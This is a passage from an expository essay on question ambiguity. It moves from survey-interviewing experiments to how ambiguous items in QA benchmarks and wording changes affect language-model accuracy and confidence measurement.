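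The interviewers worked under five sets of rules. Everyone began by reading the question exactly as written. One group could add nothing, and told respondents who asked for help to use their own interpretation. The others could explain the official definitions, either only on request or also whenever they thought it necessary, and either by reading them out or in their own words. People got the easy cases almost entirely right under all five rules. The hard cases were different, as the percentages in a later review by Conrad and Schober, in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, show:

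| What the interviewer could do | Correct on hard cases | Median interview (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Give no explanation | 28% | 3.4 |
| Read out the definition on request | 59% | 7.8 |
| Explain in own words on request | 55% | 7.4 |
| Read out the definition, also unasked | 66% | 7.6 |
| Explain in own words, also unasked | 87% | 11.5 |

The respondents had the receipts in front of them, so poor memory can't explain the 28%, and their near-perfect scores on easy cases show that they could read the documents. Nearly all the errors must therefore have come from how they understood the questions. "Error" is a slightly odd word here, because someone who counts a floor lamp as furniture is only unaware of a government convention.

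The researchers ran the groups in the first and last rows in 1996 and the three in between in 1998, so the study was not a single randomised experiment. The largest contrast, however, is between two groups from the same year. Another result suggests that the explanations helped because of their content, and not just because of the extra time and attention. In 46 hard cases, interviewers gave accurate but irrelevant parts of a definition. Respondents got 33% of these right, only slightly more than the 27% they got right with no explanation.

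Respondents could have solved most of the problem by asking what the question meant. In the four groups where they could ask, they did so in 47% of hard cases and 16% of easy ones. So they had some sense of when they needed help, but they didn't ask in more than half of the hard cases.

Respondents who didn't ask what a word meant may not have noticed the problem, or they may have found it awkward to question an ordinary word. Conrad and Schober tried to separate these explanations by putting the same questions on a computer, where respondents could click for a definition without the embarrassment of asking an interviewer. Respondents clicked in 83% of hard cases when the instructions told them to request definitions to be sure they had understood, but in 23% when the instructions mentioned only that definitions were available. Since clicking takes almost no effort, most people who didn't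 ask seem not to have realised that they might be misunderstanding anything.

People also looked up definitions more often when they needed the answer for a practical task. In another experiment in the same programme, some people had to work out the rent on a home from a table that listed prices by number of bedrooms. They looked up definitions in 48% of hard cases, compared with 23% for people answering the equivalent survey questions. A misreading would have led to the wrong rent, whereas survey respondents lose nothing by misunderstanding. The doubt people show about a question depends partly on whether they have a reason to check, so an absence of doubt is poor evidence that the question is clear.

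### Real households

The researchers designed half of the laboratory cases to be hard, but such cases might be rare in real life. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, therefore interviewed 227 people from a national US sample about their own homes and purchases. Each person answered the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. The first interview always used fixed wording with no explanations. The second used the same format for 118 people, but interviewers could explain the questions freely to the other 109.

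When the interviewer could explain the questions in the second interview, 22% of answers changed, compared with 11% when the wording was fixed again. The 11% is needed to interpret the 22%, because people asked the same question twice do not always give the same answer. One respondent who had said that five people lived in the home changed the answer to four after learning that the survey did not count a relative away at college.

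Changed answers are not necessarily better, so the researchers also asked everyone who reported a purchase to list what they had bought. In the first interviews, 57% of the listed purchases fit the official definitions. The figure was still 57% in the second round of fixed-wording interviews, but it rose to 95% when interviewers could explain the questions.

Conrad and Schober later took the difference between 22% and 11% as a rough estimate of how often people's circumstances were hard to match to the questions. This probably understates how often people misread the questions, since someone who wrongly counts a lamp as furniture but also bought a sofa answers "yes" on either reading. Another factor could push the estimate up. The interviewers who could explain the questions also warned respondents that official definitions might differ from their own, so some of the effect may come from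 the warning.

In the transcribed interviews, respondents asked for help with only 6 of 165 questions, and interviewers volunteered almost all the explanations. Most of these were unnecessary, as 76% of the interviewers' departures from the script led to no change in the answer. Interviews also took longer with explanations, with a median of nine minutes compared with five without.

Writing better questions would be cheaper, and it can work when people misunderstand only a few points. Conrad and Schober counted 139 misunderstandings of a question about moving expenses, and in 130 of them people had included the cost of their own travel or of moving without professional help. A few extra words would deal with both. But the definition of household furniture had 26 parts, and people misunderstood 23 of them. A question that covered them all would be too long to follow.

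### The same words or the same meaning

These experiments were part of a long dispute about what a survey should hold constant. Supporters of strict standardisation, such as Fowler and Mangione (1990), want every respondent to hear the same words. They argue that interviewers who improvise may explain a question differently or nudge people towards an answer, so the results will depend partly on the interviewer. Critics reply that people who hear the same words may still understand the question differently, so interviewers should keep the meaning the same, even if they have to change the wording.

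Both sides agree that ambiguity distorts results, and Fowler's own 1992 study is evidence of it. His remedy was to put a clearer definition in the script, so that every respondent would hear it. The two sides disagree about whether a script can anticipate enough of the misunderstandings, and whether interviewers can be trusted to deal with the rest.

One worry is that interviewers will mislead people. In the household study they rarely did, giving accurate definitions for 116 of the 121 questions on which they offered any. Another worry is that answers will vary from interviewer to interviewer. The study found no sign of this, but only five interviewers used the freer method, and the study's design ruled out the usual statistical test.

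West, Conrad and colleagues tested this objection in a national face-to-face experiment, reported in *Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects?* (2018). They measured how much more alike answers were when the same interviewer had collected them. Letting interviewers explain questions improved the answers without often or substantially increasing this similarity. Where the similarity rose slightly, the gain from reduced bias was larger. The objection is therefore much weaker for factual questions, at least when interviewers are properly trained.

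Opinion questions looked harder, because explaining what a survey means by "abortion" or "approve" could influence the answer. Conrad and Schober did not extend their conclusions to them. *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) tested opinion questions and found that the benefits held there too.

The stronger objection now is the added interview time. Across the five laboratory groups, each extra minute was associated with a gain in accuracy of about seven percentage points on hard cases. In *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker accept that the extra time may not be worthwhile if hard cases are rare or the survey doesn't need precise answers.

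### Opinions about things that do not exist

People will also answer questions that they cannot have understood, because the subject does not exist. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans for their views on the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third of respondents gave an opinion. The Huffington Post, which later repeated the experiment with the polling company YouGov, reports that the share ranged from 20 to 40 percent across Bishop's surveys. The share depends heavily on the setting, including whether the survey offers "don't know" as an answer.

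Researchers have offered two explanations, which correspond closely to ignorance and ambiguity. The "mental coin-flip" account is that people have no opinion and pick an answer more or less at random to get past the question. The "imputed meaning" account is that they guess what the act is about from its name and give their real opinion of that. For example, someone who favours open government and assumes the Public Affairs Act is about that may sincerely support the act, even though the researchers never said what it was about.

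Researchers cannot tell from the answers alone which of these happened, so they have looked for other evidence. In the Huffington Post's version, which mentioned the president's position, Republicans were over ten times more likely than Democrats to disagree with the president, a pattern that coin-flipping would not produce. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) also favoured imputed meaning, having found that people in Britain who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on fictitious issues.

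Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, disagree. They asked 1,288 people in Germany about a list of organisations that included six invented ones, such as the World Space Agency and the Prague Energy Transition Initiative, and timed the replies. People were more likely to give an opinion of an invented organisation when they answered faster than they usually did. Andersen and colleagues take this as a sign of low effort, and argue that earlier findings may reflect the pressure of talking to an interviewer. That may be right for online surveys, but the opinions could also have been faster because guessing what a World Space Agency does takes hardly any time, while deciding to leave a question unanswered may take longer.

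### What carries over to language models

The floor lamp experiment separated misreading from ignorance by giving respondents all the facts they needed. An evaluator can do the same with a model by putting the cast lists of both Jungle Book films in the prompt and asking who voiced the snake. If the model can read a cast list, any remaining split between Holloway and Johansson comes from the wording of the question. The government had an official definition of furniture, but nothing makes either film the correct one, so this experiment can show that the wording is ambiguous but not which film the model should choose.

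The household study suggests a control for the test in which an evaluator fills in a missing detail, such as "2016". The evaluator should also repeat the original question unchanged, because some answers will change from run to run anyway.

Asking a question repeatedly is easier with a model than with people. Conrad and Schober could get only two answers from each person, and people may remember what they said the week before. A model can answer the same question thousands of times, and its earlier answers won't affect later ones if each conversation starts without any stored record of the others. The evaluator can also vary the wording between conversations, as experiments with paraphrased questions do.

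*Why Don't You Know?* found that models tend to pick one interpretation of an ambiguous question and answer it, so waiting for a model to ask for clarification is no more reliable than it was with people.

The respondent's own explanation is the part of cognitive interviewing that transfers least well to language models. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong report that even people have little access to the basis of their attitudes, and that asking them why they hold a view can produce unreliable answers. A model's account of how it read a question is also generated text, and may not describe what produced its answer.

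It is also hard to choose when to ask the model for a paraphrase. If the evaluator asks after the model has answered, the model can give a paraphrase that fits its answer. If the evaluator asks first, the paraphrase becomes part of the prompt and may change the answer. If the evaluator asks in a separate conversation, the model may interpret the question differently than it did when answering. A paraphrase can still suggest an interpretation that the evaluator hadn't considered. The evaluator can then write that interpretation into the question and see whether the answers change.

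## Finding the ambiguous questions in a test set

Survey researchers can discuss every draft question with a handful of people because a questionnaire is short. A test set for language models may hold thousands of questions, and the evaluator often has to use one that somebody else wrote. Before interpreting a model's confidence, the evaluator needs to know roughly how many of the questions have more than one reading, and preferably which ones. People or a language model can label the ambiguous questions. An evaluator building a new test set can also write the questions under rules meant to leave only one right answer.

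### Searching Wikipedia for every answer

The best-known human effort is *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020). Earlier work had assumed that each question had one clear answer. Min and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to check 14,042 questions for ambiguity. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia.

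Each worker received a question and a search box limited to English Wikipedia, and had to find every plausible answer. A worker who found several had to rewrite the question once for each answer, changing as few words as possible. Workers rewrote "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" as one question about the premiere at a London cinema (4 November 2001) and another about the general release (16 November). The rewrites state each reading of the question, so they are more informative than a note that it seems unclear.

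Two workers separately annotated each question in the development and test sets. A third then reviewed their work and searched Wikipedia again, unless the first two had given identical answers. Workers found more than one answer for about 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. In the training set, where one worker annotated each question without review, the figure was 47%. Min and colleagues think that single workers missed some answers, so the measured amount of ambiguity depends partly on how thoroughly annotators search.

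Workers agreed more when reviewing answers than when finding them. When Min and colleagues scored one worker's list of answers against the other's, the average match was 61 out of 100. When two of the researchers redid 50 of the reviews, their match with the original reviewers was 89. Most people can recognize a valid second answer once somebody has found it, which is a good reason to have at least two annotators list answers and a third person review both lists.

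Workers could also skip a question that was too ambiguous, such as "When did the new tax cuts go into effect?" The set therefore leaves out some of the most ambiguous questions.

### A low threshold

Someone who searches Wikipedia for every possible answer will find distinctions that the asker never considered. Few people who ask when a Harry Potter film came out are thinking of the London premiere. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, mostly avoided AmbigQA's labels for this reason. They object that its workers applied inconsistent thresholds for ambiguity, and that telling workers to list all plausible answers led to much finer distinctions than other data sets make.

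Cole and colleagues suggest that all queries may be somewhat ambiguous. People who ask "Where is the world cup going to be?" usually want to know the country, but a fan who lives in that country may want to know the cities. If all queries are somewhat ambiguous, the finding that "over half" of the questions are ambiguous reflects the workers' instructions as much as the questions.

In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter definition, under which a question is ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous by this definition, because the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. AmbigQA lists a peak, a state and a country as separate answers to "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?", but that question isn't ambiguous by this definition,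 because all three answers describe the same place.

Lee and colleagues relabelled 1,679 AmbigQA questions under a stricter definition of ambiguity, after removing questions whose answers change over time. They moved 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way. Their totals imply that 605 of the questions were ambiguous under the old labels, so about a third of those became unambiguous. If the same held for the whole development set, its share of ambiguous questions would fall from about a half to about a third.

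The stricter definition also has unclear cases. Lee and colleagues count "When did the Simpsons first air on television?" as ambiguous because the family appeared in a short film in 1987 and in its own show in 1989. But one sentence could give both dates without contradiction. Two of the researchers labelled 150 questions separately and agreed on 88%, but a third of those were defective queries such as "what is the", which are easy to classify.

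The right threshold depends on what the labels are for. A chatbot can give both the peak and the state without asking which one the user wants. The ambiguity matters more to an evaluator, because a model that correctly names the peak may be marked wrong if the answer key lists only the state. AmbigQA's low threshold is therefore easier to defend for checking a test set than for deciding when a chatbot should ask a clarifying question.

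### Letting a model do the labelling

Min and colleagues paid 75 cents for each annotation and 15 cents for each review, and recruited full-time workers who had passed a qualification test. A language model is much cheaper, but the early results were poor. Min and colleagues' classifier, which saw only the question, was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label. Cole and colleagues reached 58% accuracy on a set in which 53% of the questions were ambiguous.

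In *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025) describe earlier attempts to detect ambiguity with prompts as mostly no better than guessing. They had a model generate several answers to each question and trained a small classifier to infer ambiguity from those answers, with accuracy of up to 70.8%. Such a classifier can label a question ambiguous when the model just doesn't know the answer.

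Lee and colleagues' comparison shows how bad this can get. They scored detectors by F1, an average of two shares that is high only if both are: the share of flagged questions that really are ambiguous, and the share of ambiguous questions that the detector flags. On their factual questions, flagging everything scored 49.7 out of 100. Using the entropy of a model's answers also scored 49.7, because it flagged almost everything. The model Qwen2.5-14B scored 45.3 when the prompt included instructions about ambiguity. Their own trained detector, which checks whether candidate answers contradict one another, reached 61.3. That is the best of the group but still well short of what an evaluator would want before deleting questions. (Other researchers look for signs of ambiguity in a model's activations, or ask the tested model whether it finds a question ambiguous.)

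### Four benchmarks under one classifier

Huang and colleagues' February 2026 preprint is the most direct attempt to measure how much ambiguity there is in widely used test sets. They distinguish four types of underspecified question:

| What the question leaves open | Example | What the reader would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary component | "Ok Google, what's the capital?" | Of which country or region? |
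| The meaning of a word or name | When the Giants last went to the playoffs | The football team or the baseball team? |
| The perspective or level of detail | When the First World War broke out | In the political or the military sense? |
| A standard or preference | The best smartwatches of 2023 | Best by what standard? |

The last type goes beyond ordinary ambiguity because "best" allows a range of standards, not just a few definite readings.

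To choose a classifier, they tested ten open models on 855 questions from three existing data sets, about half of them underspecified. They also used 150 questions that an author trained in linguistics had checked by hand. The best was a small model, Qwen3-4B, with an accuracy of 0.71 on the larger set and 0.77 on the hand-checked one. A version eight times its size scored 0.70 and 0.72. The prompt asked whether a query was "fully specified" or "underspecified" but defined neither term, so the threshold depended on how the model interpreted those words.

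They then ran the classifier on 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and on all 824 questions in FRAMES. HotpotQA and FRAMES include questions that require combining several facts. In the preprint, the share of flagged questions ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA to 53.4% in FRAMES. The abstract of the later version, which Huang and colleagues published in July 2026, gives a range of 16% to over 60%.

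GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all the questions without supporting documents, and both scored significantly lower on the flagged questions in all four sets. This could be because ambiguity causes errors or because the classifier flags hard questions. One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a famous Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier identified the composer as Franz Liszt and flagged the question because the father's cause of death is contested. That doubt concerns a fact, not the meaning of the question. If a small model flags questions as ambiguous because it has difficulty finding the answers, its flags will partly measure ignorance.

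### What happened after rewriting

Huang and colleagues next had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the flagged questions to make them fully specified. Each model then answered the questions that the other had rewritten. The scores below measure how many words an answer shares with the answer key, on a scale of 0 to 100%:

| Flagged questions from | GPT-4o, original → rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original → rewritten |
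|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% → 57.3% | 38.8% → 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% → 51.8% | 41.2% → 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% → 83.6% | 76.0% → 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% → 41.6% | 37.1% → 46.5% |

The only decline may come from the scoring method. When a language model judged whether the answers were right, Gemini's score on TriviaQA rose from 84.3% to 87.6%.

These gains may overstate how often the models knew the answers and had only misread the questions, because the rewriting model saw the correct answer and was instructed to write a question which that answer would settle "without dispute". Huang and colleagues call the experiment an upper bound for this reason. They also checked whether the rewritten questions gave the answers away, by measuring how many words each question shared with its answer. The overlap usually rose after rewriting but stayed small, at about 0.1 or less on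 a scale from 0 to 1.

A rewrite can give away a step towards the answer, which a word count cannot detect. One FRAMES question asks who was King of Siam during the sixth-deadliest single-day terrorist attack in US history. The rewritten version names the attack, the Bath School bombing, and dates it to May 1927, although working out which attack was meant was most of the original task. The rewritten vaccine question likewise names the disease, typhoid fever. In another case, the answer was "colonial colleges" and the rewrite asked for a category based on "their founding during the colonial period".

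Other rewrites correctly supply a missing assumption without giving the answer. The answer key for "Which month of the year came second in the Roman calendar?" says April, and GPT-4o first answered February. After the rewriter added that March was then the first month, GPT-4o answered April. Even here, the added assumption makes the question easier.

Huang and colleagues rewrote only the flagged questions, so we don't know how much the same rewriting would have helped with clear ones. An evaluator could easily run this control by giving the rewriter a sample of unflagged questions with their answers, using the same prompt, and measuring how much scores rise. If GPT-4o gained 20 points on flagged questions and 12 on clear ones, only about 8 points could plausibly be due to removing ambiguity. Without this control, the rewriting results show that some errors come from the wording, but not what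 share.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

The flagged shares also need adjusting, because a classifier with an accuracy of 0.77 makes many mistakes. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Sensitivity is the share of ambiguous questions that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of clear questions that it leaves alone. If s is the true share of ambiguous questions,

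flagged share = s × sensitivity + (1 − s) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for s gives

s = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Huang and colleagues report accuracy but neither of these rates. If both are 0.77, the estimate for FRAMES is (0.534 − 0.23) / 0.54, or about 56%. The correction is small because about half of the questions are ambiguous, so the number wrongly flagged nearly equals the number missed.

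The same assumption, that the error rates from the labelled questions apply to the test set, fails for TriviaQA. With a specificity of 0.77, the classifier would flag 23% of the questions even if none were ambiguous. It flagged only 15.9%, so the formula estimates that −13% of the questions are ambiguous, which is impossible. The sampling error on 1,000 questions is only a little over one percentage point, too small to explain the gap. The specificity on TriviaQA must have been at least 0.84. A higher specificity makes sense because quiz writers try to write questions with only one answer, and their questions probably include fewer borderline cases than data sets made for studying ambiguity.

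If the rates don't carry over to TriviaQA, there is little reason to trust them for FRAMES. An accuracy of 0.77 on an evenly split set could also come from a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.64. The FRAMES estimate would then be 32%, or 80% if the two rates were reversed.

A better method is to have people label a random sample from the test set itself. Suppose the classifier flags 160 of 1,000 questions. People check 100 of the flagged questions and find that 60 are ambiguous, then check 100 of the others and find that 5 are. The estimated share of ambiguous questions is 0.16 × 0.60 + 0.84 × 0.05, or about 14%. This takes 200 human judgements and doesn't rely on error rates from another data set, though the estimate still depends on people's threshold for calling a question ambiguous.

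An evaluator who wants to delete the ambiguous questions needs to know which ones they are, not just how many there are. Suppose 20% of 1,000 questions are ambiguous, and a classifier correctly labels 77% of the ambiguous questions and 77% of the clear ones. It would flag 154 ambiguous questions and 184 clear ones. Deleting all 338 would remove more clear questions than ambiguous ones and still leave 46 ambiguous questions in the test set. A classifier this accurate is useful for choosing which questions people should read first, but its labels alone shouldn't determine which questions are deleted.

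### Writing questions that have one answer

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to keep ambiguous questions out of their test set from the start. The set, SimpleQA, contains 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI's paid annotators wrote under strict rules. Each question had to state the scope of its answer. Annotators had to ask "which city" or "which company" when asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "where" could be answered with either "Chicago" or the name of a law firm. Similarly, they had to write "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". Answers could not change over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season.

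Next, a language model checked for questions that broke the rules, and these were sent back for revision. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer and judged whether the question had a single, indisputable answer. Wei and colleagues dropped any question if the two answers differed or the second trainer doubted that it had such an answer.

When a third trainer answered 1,000 of the surviving questions, about 3% had real faults. Ambiguity was one of the most common faults. For example, one question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. This check relies on disagreement between trainers, so it misses a less obvious reading when all three take the same obvious one. SimpleQA's threshold for calling a question ambiguous is therefore much higher than AmbigQA's.

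Wei and colleagues also wanted the questions to be difficult, so trainers collected four responses to each draft from OpenAI models and kept the question only if at least one response was wrong. This rule works against the other rules, because a model is more likely to be marked wrong on a question with a hidden second reading. Suppose 3% of the drafts are ambiguous, and at least one response is marked wrong for 90% of those but only 50% of the clear ones. Then more than 5% of the questions kept are ambiguous.

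The later clean-up of SimpleQA is consistent with this. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut it to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They first removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, keeping questions that three leading models had all answered wrongly where they had a choice. They then checked the remaining 1,218 questions against their sources and removed 101 because the question was clearly ambiguous or the sources supported different answers. Those 101 were 8.3% of the questions checked, whereas Wei and colleagues had estimated 3% for faults of every kind. Selection for difficulty may explain the increase, but Haas and colleagues may also have checked more carefully.

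Haas and colleagues removed 44 questions about numbers because the sources differed too much. For the others, they kept the wording and changed the answer key to accept a range. For example, the key for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and the new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Together, these repairs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. They then discarded 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly, which lowered the score to 55.6. The final score is close to the original, but fewer of the remaining errors should come from flawed questions or keys.

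### What the rules leave out

Questions that pass all these tests are unlike the ones people usually ask. One question in SimpleQA Verified is how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season. The original SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and about a third of its answers were dates. Obscure facts with an exact date or number suit writers whose questions must be both unambiguous and difficult.

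Selecting for difficulty also distorts measured calibration. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 100 draft questions with 75% confidence and gets 75 right. If the writers discard half of the questions it got right and keep all those it got wrong, its accuracy on the rest is 60%, and it looks overconfident. Wei and colleagues found that models consistently overstated their confidence on SimpleQA. The models may well be overconfident, but the way trainers chose the questions would also make them look overconfident, at least if they make the same mistakes as the models used for screening.

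*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a newer test set, FACTS Parametric, that deals with part of the problem. It starts from questions in which many users had shown an interest, which makes its topics more typical. But it keeps only questions that models found hard, and only facts that never change or that the question ties to a date, such as who was US president in 1995, so it still excludes questions that depend on an unstated date.

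Confidence measures are a poorer guide to ignorance on questions like those in AmbigQA, so good results on these sets may not carry over to real users' questions. An evaluator can keep the ambiguous questions, label them, and report results for ambiguous and unambiguous questions separately.

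## Rewording the question and the request for confidence

Once an evaluator knows which questions are ambiguous, an obvious next step is to change some words and see whether the model's confidence moves. Researchers use "prompt variation" for several quite different changes, which the Jungle Book question can illustrate:

| Change | Example | What a shift in the results can reveal |
|---|---|---|
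| A paraphrase that keeps every reading | "In The Jungle Book, who did the snake's voice?" | How far the result depends on the form of words |
| An edit that narrows the readings | "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film The Jungle Book?" | Whether the doubt was about which film the asker meant |
| A new request for confidence | "How likely is your answer to be right?" instead of "Give your confidence from 0 to 100" | How far the number depends on the way of asking for it |

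Only the narrowing edit directly helps distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. The other two changes show how noisy the confidence measure is, which the evaluator needs to know first. If confidence rises by ten points when the evaluator adds "2016", but also moves by ten points when the sentence is only reordered, the rise is weak evidence that the question was ambiguous.

### A faithful paraphrase is just as ambiguous

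Like the original question, the paraphrase "In The Jungle Book, who did the snake's voice?" doesn't specify which film. The model that knows both casts and the model that guesses between the two names can both split their answers evenly under every paraphrase, as they did under the original wording, so the evaluator can't use agreement across paraphrases to distinguish them.

Disagreement across paraphrases doesn't separate ambiguity from ignorance either. Suppose the well-informed model takes the question to be about the older film 80% of the time under one wording and 20% under another. Its share of "Holloway" answers falls from 80% to 20%, although it knows both casts perfectly. A guessing model could show the same shift because one wording favours one name. In Cole and colleagues' formula, the wording changed P(reading | question) for the first model and P(answer | reading) for the second,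 but an evaluator who sees only the answers can't tell which changed.

### Sampling over paraphrases

Paraphrases can still improve a confidence measure. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated paraphrases of 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. For example, "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" became "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They kept the total number of answers per question fixed and varied how many wordings they spread those answers over.

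When GPT-3.5 answered each TriviaQA question six times with the same wording, the semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 75.6% of the time. When it answered six different wordings once each, this rose to 80.3%. On Natural Questions, the same change raised the figure only from 60.2% to 62.0%. Rewording may help because a particular wording can lead a model to favor certain answers, and asking again in the same words mostly repeats them.

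Cox and colleagues measured how well uncertainty ranks answers, though they describe the gain as an improvement in calibration. A model that gave 95% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one would rank them perfectly but be badly calibrated if half its answers were wrong. The models they tested are also old. With twelve answers spread over six wordings, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gained about four points on TriviaQA, while the base model of the same size gained less than one.

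In their own measure of uncertainty, Cox and colleagues convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculate how widely these lists vary. The total variance is the sum of the average variance among answers to the same wording, which they label aleatoric, and the variance between the averages for different wordings, which they label epistemic.

Those labels don't match the usual meaning of the words. The model that guesses evenly between Holloway and Johansson under every wording has no variance between wordings, so the method labels all of its uncertainty aleatoric, even though the cause is ignorance. For the well-informed model that moved from 80% to 20%, a yes-or-no score for "Holloway" has a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 is between wordings. The method would label 36% of that uncertainty epistemic, although the model isn't missing any facts about either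 film. Cox and colleagues also use the terms "paraphrase uncertainty" and "sampling uncertainty", which are safer.

Cox and colleagues also report the share of variance that lies between wordings, to measure how sensitive a model is to phrasing. Even a model that ignores phrasing gets a share above zero, because averages of a few random answers differ by chance. They put this baseline at one divided by the number of answers per wording, or 16.7% for six answers. Llama 2 chat scored 38.0% on TriviaQA and the base model 34.0%, with two wordings and six answers to each. They conclude that training for chat made the model more sensitive to phrasing.

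This conclusion is shaky. The formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which gives a score of 50% to any question where the answers don't vary. If the reported figures are averages over questions, a model that ignored phrasing but never varied its answer on 64% of the questions would also score 38%. Chat models tend to give the same answer repeatedly more than base models do, which could produce the gap between the two. The chat model scored only 53.5% with six wordings and two answers to each, where the baseline is also 50%.

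### Rewording the instructions

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, kept the question the same and reworded the instructions around it, partly to avoid introducing ambiguity. Their ten versions of the instructions included "Answer the question, give ONLY the answer" and "Provide an answer with minimal words for the question". They tested eleven models on 1,000 questions from each of four data sets.

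Robustness, in their framework, means that confidence stays the same when the instructions change but the answer doesn't. For each question, they kept the prompts whose answers were equivalent to the default prompt's answer and calculated the standard deviation of the confidence values. They then averaged the standard deviations over questions and subtracted the result from 1. Sensitivity means that confidence changes when the answer's meaning changes. To measure it, they drew ten answers to one prompt, grouped them by meaning, and compared the confidence gap between the largest and smallest groups with the gaps inside the largest group.

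They compared ten confidence measures. These are the results for six of them on Natural Questions, averaged over models, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy as the calibration error:

| Measure | Calibration error | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, adjusted for length | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
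| Stated confidence | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Classifier on activations at the end of the answer | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Linear probe on activations at the end of the question | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Separate classifier that reads the question and answer | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The other four, two rescaled versions of answer probability and two scores computed from internal activations, each had a sensitivity of 0.03 or 0.04. Xia and colleagues left out agreement among repeated answers because their tests need a separate score for each answer, so the results don't cover semantic entropy.

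High robustness is easy to get, since a model that always reported 95% confidence would have a perfect robustness score. Stated confidence has the best robustness in the table and the worst calibration. The linear probe's output can't depend on the answer because the probe uses activations from before the model writes one.

Low sensitivity is harder to interpret when questions are ambiguous. A model that knows both Jungle Book casts should be equally confident in "Holloway" and "Johansson", since each is right on one reading, but this would count against the measure as low sensitivity. AmbigQA also took its questions from Natural Questions, so the problem probably affects many of these items. Xia and colleagues compared pairs of answers that were both right or both wrong with pairs in which only one was right. For the "True" measure, sensitivity was 0.23 in the first case and 0.35 in the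 second, so the score only partly reflects correctness.

The filtering also hides some of the effect of wording. On PopQA, a set of questions about less famous people and things, only 64% of the prompts gave an answer equivalent to the default one. The robustness score leaves out the rest, where rewording the instructions changed the answer.

### Changing the request for confidence

Xia and colleagues ran a further test only on stated confidence, which uses separate prompts for the answer and the confidence. Robustness averaged 0.986 over the four data sets when they reworded the answer prompt and 0.913 when they reworded the confidence prompt. These figures mean that stated confidence had an average standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points in the first case and 8.7 in the second.

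The first figure was almost bound to be high because Xia and colleagues had kept only equivalent answers, so the model was rating its confidence in nearly the same text each time. An average can also hide large swings. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions to a question about the element with the symbol Ti, but stated a confidence of 1 five times and 0 five times. The question wrongly gives titanium's atomic weight as 22, which may partly explain the split. An average of 1.4 points could come from fewer than 3% of questions swinging like that while the rest never moved.

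Some of the variation in the second figure comes from Xia and colleagues' scoring. Five of their seven confidence prompts asked for a number and two asked for a phrase, which they converted into a number. The strongest phrase, "Almost Certain", counts as 0.95. A model that was completely certain every time would therefore show a standard deviation of about two points just from the conversion.

In the revised version of *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) ran a smaller check on two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kale used one prompt to ask for a confidence rating between 0 and 1, and another to ask for an answer accompanied by a confidence score between 0 and 1. Across 100 questions, the correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.84 to 0.88. This is reassuring about small changes in wording, but the prompts share a scale and most of their vocabulary, so the check doesn't test larger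 changes. Correlation also wouldn't detect a 0.1 increase in every score, which would matter a lot for calibration. Kale had already removed ambiguous questions, so the check can't show how stable confidence is on those.

Confidence measurements agree much less when the format changes more. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five verbal labels, and a decision to answer or pass. The correlations between these formats were 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247. A ceiling effect explains some of the weak correlation, since 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher, leaving little variation to correlate. But the formats also contradicted each other. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so passing makes sense only below about 67% confidence. The model nevertheless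 passed in 26.8% of the cases where its stated confidence was 90 or more.

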